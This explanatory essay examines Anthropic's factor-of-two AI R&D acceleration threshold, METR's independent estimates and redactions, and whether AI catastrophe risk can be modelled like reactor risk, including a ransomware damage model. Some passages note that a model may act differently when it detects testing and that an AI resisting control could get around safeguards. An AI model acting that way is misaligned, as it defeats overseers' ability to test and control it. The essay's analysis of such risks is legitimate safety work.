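35 × 35 ≈ 1,200-fold in one year

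The February 2026 policy described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

The two are far apart, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Anthropic's old estimates show roughly how much more. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms and post-training together contributed a factor of 8.4. To reach 1,200-fold with the same growth in compute, methods would have to contribute:

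1,200 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 290-fold a year

log 290 ÷ log 8.4 ≈ 2.7 times the old pace

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten by now because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The agreement is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on the assumed weights. Labour would have to rise about fourfold if its weight were two-thirds instead of half, and about twentyfold if its weight were one-third.

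Evidence that researchers have become twice as productive therefore does not show that Anthropic has met the threshold. Kwa (2026), of the evaluator METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

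In July Anthropic changed the baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the new test. Anthropic compares its pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect" all this. A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

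The new baseline can make the threshold harder to reach. If progress had already risen to 1.3 times the 2018–2024 average before AI was much help, a doubling now means 2.6 times that average. But the change made sense, because Anthropic wanted to detect research that speeds itself up, and a new kind of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

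### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic published its first risk report under the rewritten policy in February 2026. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Claude models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were poorly framed and offered answers that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one.

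METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI might speed research up substantially, and dangerously, long before then. A survey about whether the model can replace a researcher would not detect this speedup.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That absence is weak evidence, since a company might not publicize such a success. METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

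Staff surveys remained controversial. One survey figure suggested that the Claude Mythos model had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It suggests that Anthropic should say so if it doesn't find the survey meaningful, and should publish its senior researchers' views on a precisely defined measure. The request is sensible because a figure of four could mean anything from faster typing to four times as many discoveries.

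### Less than two, or roughly two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August replaced impressions of how much AI had sped up research with a numerical factor. The public version reported that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that other causes had produced the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

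*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

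METR was right about this. "Less than two" is falsely precise, even without decimal places, because it excludes values that the evidence allowed. If the August estimate was about as uncertain as the one METR later made, and the uncertainty was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, then a central estimate of 1.97 implies about a 46 percent chance that the true factor was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not to a level that readers could safely ignore.

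In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. So METR and Anthropic had nearly the same view of the evidence and disagreed mainly about how to describe it to the public.

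### METR's own estimate

METR published its own study on the same day, November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but that companies give it free access to their models.

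METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index devised by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests into one scale, so analysts can compare models of very different ability. They plot each leading model's score against its date, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first.

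Such a ratio can depend on a handful of models. In an earlier fit, Anthropic drew its baseline through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above the line, or five months' progress at that rate. Measured against the same baseline, factors of 1.9 and 2 differ by only 1.4 points a year.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor |
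|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical error under one set of choices. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much those choices matter, and a factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. A curve fitted to the 1.5 to 2.8 interval gives about a 37 percent chance that the factor is above two if the curve's median is 1.9, and about a 56 percent chance if the curve is centred on the middle of the interval. The main estimate therefore can't show whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

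One choice is whether to count models that only the company can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, and that it did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's published reports. Internal models belong in a measure of how fast a company is progressing, but outsiders who rely on public models will get a lower figure and have no way to correct it.

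Including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. In the second case, the Anthropic-only figure is probably the better guide to real ability. An estimate covering every developer would be closer to what the 2024 threshold described, since that version concerned the world's most capable model, whereas the July version concerns Anthropic's own pace.

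METR also had to judge how much of the current acceleration AI had caused. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. If the factor-of-two threshold counted only AI's contribution, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 at that share. The July wording requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, so 80 percent is easily enough.

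A trend can also accelerate without anyone working faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total. A capability trend that combines several companies could speed up in the same way.

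### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the kinds of evidence that were missing and say which findings depended on them.

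The redacted material includes forecasts of future models' performance, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow that acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that the index is only the part of the case METR could show, and that the full case is stronger. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

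Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since publishing a method for faster AI research would help other companies speed up too. Readers can reproduce the arithmetic for a factor of 1.9, but it does not settle the question. Because of the redactions, they have to trust METR about the evidence that might settle it.

### Met on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

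A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model) that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model, while the other concerns the company's future pace. But a reader who saw only the system card would have got the opposite impression. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

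A company has good reason to count expected progress, because measured progress lags behind the actual pace of research. Suppose that pace doubles overnight, and the company measures progress over the past twelve months. The measured speed-up is 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six, and two only after a full year. Test scores add to the delay, because researchers finish the work behind a model before anyone can test it. A company that waited for the measured speed-up to reach two would start preparing its safeguards about a year late.

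However, outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw forecasts of this kind, but Anthropic removed them from the published study. METR could respond to the earlier claim of "less than two" with a calculated figure of 1.97, but nobody outside the company can make a similar calculation about the November decision.

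Development continued after the threshold was met. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and assessing more systematically whether its models are safe. It said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Did the number help?

The dispute can be read as a clear case of false precision. Whether Anthropic had met the threshold depended on which models the analysts counted, which years they used as a baseline and how they fitted the lines. Reasonable choices gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9 times the normal pace. A company progressing at 1.97 times that pace faces practically the same dangers as one at 2.03. People argued for months about whether Anthropic had met the threshold and learned little about whether its safeguards were good enough.

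On the other reading, the number worked as a public commitment should. METR could compare "less than two" with the private figures and tell readers that the public version understated the acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study or see its unredacted version, could compare the published findings with the policy and conclude on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had promised to act when AI sped up its research "significantly", it could have answered both by saying that the speed-up was not yet significant. The sixfold buffer that the company dropped in 2024 would have been harder to challenge this way, because nobody could locate the danger point it was supposed to be measured from.

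The second reading is more persuasive, with two reservations. The number was useful only because Anthropic let METR see the private report. Readers of the public version could not know that "less than two" meant 1.97. It is also unclear whether outside criticism changed the company's decision. Three days before METR published, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold, but METR's staff had been working with the company until the previous week. Anthropic may have been responding to METR's staff, to its own new data or to its lawyers.

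The line itself is still arbitrary. This would matter less if the company's duties grew gradually with the speed-up, because an error of a few percent would then change little. For example, the company might have to add some monitoring at a factor of 1.5 and more at 2.

### Which rule would have settled it earlier

Anthropic's threshold specified a factor but not how sure the company had to be that it had reached that factor. Regulators specify this openly. The NRC uses means, and the FDA used upper bounds for diabetes drugs. The choice between them makes a large difference here. The table assumes that every estimate has an error band proportional to METR's, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9.

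| Rule for treating the threshold as met | Central estimate at which it applies |
|---|---|
| The lower end of the band reaches 2 | 2.5 |
| The central estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 |
| The upper end of the band reaches 2 | 1.4 |

Under the first rule, Anthropic would not have met the threshold even in November. Under the second, 1.97 falls just short, so the answer would depend on small choices of method. Under the third, the private August estimate would have exceeded the threshold, and the company would have had to act about three months earlier than it did.

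A burden of proof like the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy gives the same answer without an exact band. A company that privately considers it plausible that it has exceeded the factor-of-two threshold can't make the case that it is safely below it. OpenAI applied this kind of rule to its Astra model in the same month.

The rules also respond differently as measurement gets worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is already getting worse. Worse measurement widens the band, which makes the first rule apply later and leaves the second unchanged. Only the third rule becomes stricter as the evidence gets weaker, which gives a developer a reason to measure well.

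The third rule in effect lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.4 and would cause false alarms, and a company that chose it should say so. Whether those false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company must do when the threshold is met. Closer monitoring and another report are a small burden compared with the harm of missing a real acceleration, so for those the upper end is a sensible test. If the company had to stop training, there would be a better case for requiring stronger evidence.

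No rule of this kind works if the company can choose its method after seeing the results. Anthropic could have stated in July which models it would count, which period it would use as the baseline and how it would calculate the band. METR could then have checked the August figure against that method, and Anthropic would have had to explain any later change publicly.

The word "expect" needs a similar definition. In August, Anthropic estimated its speed-up at just under two and thought AI would contribute more to its next models, so it had good reason to expect to pass two soon and could have applied its own July wording then. A test such as "more likely than not within six months" would have required Anthropic to make a dated forecast in August, which outsiders could have compared with the result the following February.

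## Whether AI risk can be quantified the way reactor risk was

Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold measures how fast AI is improving, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it will do. Some researchers want developers to estimate the harm directly, as reactor analysts do. The European Union, in its code of practice, already asks AI developers for "state of the art" risk modelling. But Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

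### Proposals for estimating the harm

Koessler and colleagues want an acceptable level of risk to guide the choice of capability thresholds. They found that other industries rarely use a risk limit indirectly like this, though American nuclear regulation is an exception. A capability threshold for AI would serve a similar purpose to the NRC's limit on core damage, which stands in for its goals on deaths.

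Setting a risk limit in advance prevents a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing how risky its model is. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as NASA did when it needed approval to launch plutonium. Such a limit needs both a severity and a probability, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives only the severity. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one event.

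*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) keeps the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but drops exact probabilities. Assessors examine how a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use could each lead to harm. They trace the path forward from the system and backward from the harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

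Suppose assessors put the chance of an accident between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year, and the deaths it would cause between 100 and 1,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.01 and 1 per year, a hundredfold range. Bands like these avoid meaningless decimals, but they can still be falsely precise if the assessors have no good reason to choose one band over an adjacent one.

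The nonprofit SaferAI goes further and calculates a distribution of yearly damage. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method and calls the field "still in its infancy". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### One model, step by step

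One of the nine scenarios concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who attack companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The model multiplies four inputs: the number of gangs, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

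The team began with a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. To estimate the number of gangs, it started from 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers and assumed that about 200 were gangs of this size. It then multiplied by the share that attack companies of this size (40 percent), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40 percent), and the share that break in through software flaws (29 percent):

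200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which the team rounded to 10

Its range for this number ran from 1 to 40. For the number of attempts, the team estimated that a gang could realistically manage 150 a year, but figures on past attacks suggested 350. It chose 200, although it had meant 150 as a ceiling. Multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack gave 6.4 percent. The damage was about $0.8 million per successful attack, mostly the cost of recovery. The result was:

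10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The team could partly check this figure. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these gangs, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The rough agreement is encouraging, but many combinations of gang numbers, attempts and success rates would give the same total.

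Next, the team estimated how AI would change each input. It ranked the tasks in two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. For each input, experts estimated what gangs could do with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part made two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between.

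A computer then repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Disagreement between experts therefore widened the final range, as it did in the NRC's 1990 study of five reactors.

This work takes weeks or months, so the team also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave these results for the ransomware gangs.

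| AI that the gangs use | 5th percentile of yearly damage | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |
| A model that can do every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | 96 |

AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row may now be closer to reality. The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

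The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 19 times for the Surry reactor in 1990. The paper does report this width, but the range still depends on the model's assumptions that criminals can get past an AI developer's safeguards and that companies don't improve their defences. The model also treats each step of an attack as a complete success or a complete failure.

A range this wide makes it hard to set a capability threshold the way Koessler and colleagues propose. Suppose a government would accept $150 million of damage a year from these gangs. Using the most likely values, the models of October 2025 are acceptable and the stronger model is not, so the threshold lies somewhere between them. All of these models are unacceptable at the 95th percentile and acceptable at the 5th. The government would have to choose a percentile before it could use the calculation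 to set the threshold.

Strangely, in two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates also gave a lower expected damage for attackers who used the best AI of 2025 than for attackers without it. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the mean.

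If an attack has a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $50 million, the mean cost is $5.9 million. An estimator who overlooks the $50 million case will put it at $1 million, which is more than 80 percent too low. Overconfidence can therefore make a dangerous technology look much safer than it is, even when the estimate of the typical case is unbiased.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps with most. They published the numbers so that other experts could say exactly which ones they disagreed with. For example, anyone who doubts the 29 percent figure for the number of gangs can already replace it.

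### Objections to AI risk probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and no theory comparable to the one astronomers use to predict asteroid impacts. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and nobody can measure how accurate their judgement is about events that almost never happen.

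This objection is strong against a probability of extinction but weaker against the ransomware model, because ransomware attacks happen every week and some of the payments can be counted. Jackson and colleagues reply that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly. But they admit that a model can't be shown to be valid until someone has checked it against outcomes, and that waiting for a catastrophe to check it would defeat the model's purpose.

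Loss of control is one of the hardest AI risks to quantify. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped correct the safety argument for particle colliders, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, where some scientists had feared that the atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of this was above about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

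There is good reason to doubt that anyone calculated such a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later wrote that ignition was impossible. The laboratory's internal 1946 report on the question compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, and found that the losses were always greater. The report therefore gave a safety margin based on physics rather than a probability.

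Tegmark's request is reasonable even though the story about Compton is doubtful, since a company that builds such a system should be able to explain why it expects to keep control. But the precedent supports answering with that explanation rather than with the probability Tegmark asked for. AI developers have no theory of how a system would escape control that is comparable to the bomb designers' theory of how the reaction would spread. Without one, a calculated probability would mostly summarize the developers' opinions.

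Carpenter and colleagues object that analysts can't assign probabilities to harms they have not imagined. They contrast AI with medicine, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how much harm it does. If a new drug damages the liver, the main question is therefore how often it happens. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. AI has little of that, and analysts tend to look only for harms that resemble past ones.

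Carpenter and colleagues still suggest quantifying the risk, with one group writing detailed stories of possible catastrophes and insurers separately estimating the probability and cost of each. The American government already asks insurers for something similar. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Each new story adds a previously unimagined harm to the list, but nobody can tell how many are still missing.

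This objection is therefore stronger against an estimate of total risk than against an estimate for one scenario. Reactor analysts had the same difficulty with fires and tsunamis, but they were studying a machine with one main job. A general-purpose AI system can do many jobs in many places, so its list of possible accidents is much longer and harder to check. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. If so, analysts could use them to show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

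Khlaaf and Myers West make the most political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper mainly about military AI. They accuse the AI industry and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing terms such as "safety case" from older industries and weakening their meanings. They also object to companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave that decision to others. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, and a design target far below it.

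Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. Safety engineers also confirm part of the complaint about language. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that safety cases for AI concentrate on tests shortly before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. But they think AI developers can correct this by using the older safety methods properly, for example by identifying hazards before training and changing the training data to reduce them.

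Khlaaf and Myers West are right that terms borrowed from older fields can make weak evidence look strong, but they flatter those fields when they write that broad democratic deliberation largely settled American safety limits. The Atomic Energy Commission started its reactor study partly to bury an alarming earlier report, and the aviation limit of one in a billion came from regulators' rough assumptions. Democratic control of these limits often came after Congress or the courts intervened.

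### Does AI have parts with known failure rates?

Skeptics of using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI usually say it needs failure data for parts, a stable system, failures that do not adapt, an operating record and an independent regulator. AI lacks all five to some degree. But the older fields also lacked several of these when they began, so each comparison has to include what those fields had at the time.

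A reactor analyst can divide a plant into pumps, valves and cables and estimate how often each fails. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI model can't be divided this way, because developers train it as a whole and can't say what most of its internal parts do. SaferAI avoids the problem by dividing the attack into steps instead. It has few records for estimating those steps, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

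Early reactor analysts also had poor data, so they borrowed failure rates from other industries or relied on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the NRC still uses expert judgement to estimate reactor risks. Drug regulators don't need failure rates for parts, because they count outcomes in patients who take the whole drug.

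A risk estimate can be useful even when a system has no separable parts, as long as someone can count outcomes. Outcomes are easier to count for AI than for reactors, because testers can run a model millions of times but can't melt down a thousand reactors to see how often the containment holds. However, tests differ from real use, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

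Dividing an attack into steps raises the same problem as the two pumps, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI gives a 60 percent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If the same skill decides all five, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Shared causes make the whole attack more likely to succeed, just as they make both pumps more likely to fail together.

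Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, too many for experts to estimate well. SaferAI's experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which captures some of the dependence between steps.

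### Does the system stay the same?

Developers release new AI models every few months and adjust them between releases, and users add new tools, so a risk estimate can be out of date before the experts finish their second round. Wisakanto and colleagues compare quantifying AI risk to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Reactors and Shuttles changed too. American reactors grew much larger in the 1960s, and the Shuttle began to shed more foam around the time of NASA's most optimistic risk estimate. Even with a drug, whose molecule stays the same, the patients and their other treatments change.

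The difference is mainly that AI models are replaced much faster than reactors. The Reactor Safety Study took three years, and the plants it described ran for decades afterward. By the time a three-year study of an AI model was finished, few people would still be using the model. Analysts could reuse the structure of a risk model and replace only the inputs that had changed, as NASA did when it applied one model of the Shuttle to 30 years of flights. Jackson and colleagues say that the workshop's experts generally wanted these updates to follow substantive new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only a schedule.

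Unlike machines, copies of a released model are identical and don't wear out, as long as the developer doesn't change the model. A test of one copy is therefore informative about the others, but any flaw in one copy is in all of them.

### Do failures adapt?

Unlike a failing reactor pump, a criminal trying to misuse an AI model deliberately looks for gaps in its safeguards. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 of the 100 ways of asking a model for dangerous help. Someone who tries one at random has a 1 percent chance of success, but someone who can try all 100 is certain to succeed. The 1 percent figure is correct as a failure rate but useless as an estimate of risk unless the analyst knows how people will search for the gap.

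Companies also adapt by repairing the flaws that criminals use, and AI can help them do it. The ransomware model leaves this out on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates are too high.

Reactor safety, the Shuttle and drug trials offer little guidance here because their analysts mostly studied accidents and side effects. Terrorism insurance is a closer precedent, since insurers have to price attacks by people who choose their targets. But the Atlanta example only estimates the losses from a specified bomb, street and wind. Estimating how likely someone is to attempt the attack, and where they would go if the street were guarded, is much harder.

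The risk from an AI system that resisted control would be even harder to assess, because the system might get around safeguards in ways its developers had not considered. This is the biggest difference between AI and the older fields. Analysts can still estimate how often an AI system makes ordinary mistakes. But for deliberate attacks, they should ask what a determined person could achieve, and treat an average over random attempts as a lower bound.

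### Is there an operating record?

People have used AI models far more than they had used reactors by 1975, but the record contains none of the catastrophes that worry analysts most. Likewise, American reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt when Rasmussen's team published its study. By the rule for failure-free tests, 300 such years would show only that the rate was probably below one core melt per 100 reactor-years, a limit 200 times the study's estimate. The Shuttle had not flown when NASA first estimated its risk. There is more evidence about the risks of new drugs, because companies test them on thousands of patients before selling them.

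Reactor analysts could use a record of smaller failures to estimate how close plants had come to disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes AI incident databases that depend on voluntary reports and can't easily share data with each other. Many reports of cyberattacks don't record whether the attackers used AI. As more criminals use it, nobody will be able to observe what attacks would have looked like without it, so estimates of how much AI adds will lose their baseline.

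Governments can correct much of this, since it results more from weak reporting than from the nature of AI. Jackson and colleagues mention NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, because it collects reports that people might hesitate to give a regulator directly. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it. Such a system would help most with hacking and fraud, and least with loss of control, where the warning signs may be hard to recognize.

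### Who checks the number?

Most estimates of an AI model's risks come from the company that developed it. Ziosi and colleagues found that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Even METR, which takes no payment from the companies, depends on them for access.

The older fields often had the same problem. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and NASA was the main judge of its own Shuttle. Only drug regulation had an agency that was separate from the makers and could keep a product off the market.

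People could calculate risk without a regulator, but its absence affected how quickly anyone corrected the results. The NRC disowned the reactor study's overall risk estimate only after Congress had pressed for an outside review, and the Air Force could not make NASA change its estimate of booster failure. Reviewers of an AI risk estimate need both access to the evidence and the power to make the company respond, because access alone would leave them unable to force a change, as the Air Force was.

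Experts at Jackson's workshop agreed that an organization that helps a company build its risk model should not also audit that risk model. Some wanted developers to produce the first version and outsiders to challenge it with their own information. This division of work is sensible because developers know their AI systems best. It also makes the company that wants to release a system responsible for making the first case.

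### Fixed rules beside the probabilities

The usual list of five premises leaves out fixed requirements, such as a reactor's containment building, that a system has to meet whatever its calculated risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five older fields: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine such requirements with probabilities.

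AI developers can't yet offer guarantees of this strength about a model's behaviour because they don't understand how it works well enough. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that can be proved safe. Developers can already put some protections outside the model, such as limiting who can use it, cutting it off from sensitive networks and monitoring what it does. These don't require understanding the model, but they are weaker than a containment building because a capable attacker or model may look for a way around them.

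When the NRC approves a small rise in calculated risk, it can tolerate an error in the calculation because other layers of protection remain. A developer that released a dangerous model based on a calculated probability might have little other protection if the calculation were wrong. This difference matters more than any shortage of data for how a risk estimate should be used. An AI risk estimate should therefore carry less weight in the decision than a reactor risk estimate of the same quality.

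### What specialists now recommend

The two open-problems papers of 2026 support more risk modelling but little confidence in the total risk estimates it produces. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a risk score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. The European code accepts estimates in any form from a word such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to present an estimate without hiding the uncertainty or the different ways harm could occur.

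Jackson and colleagues favour building several models of the same risk with different assumptions. If the models give different totals but all rank the same safeguard first, a company has good reason to start with that safeguard. If the rankings disagree, as in Stirling's energy studies, the company at least learns which assumptions to investigate. The experts were sceptical of adding detail to a single model when the data are poor, because this can make a guess look like a measurement.

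Their most practical suggestion is to test parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. If experts estimate that an AI system raises a novice's chance of breaking into a practice network from 20 to 60 percent, researchers can check this by giving the system to half of a group of novices and comparing the results. If the chance rises only to 30 percent, the experts' other estimates for the same attack deserve less trust. The trial would not show how many criminals there are or what they will do next, but researchers can finish it much sooner than a study of the whole path from an AI system to a disaster.
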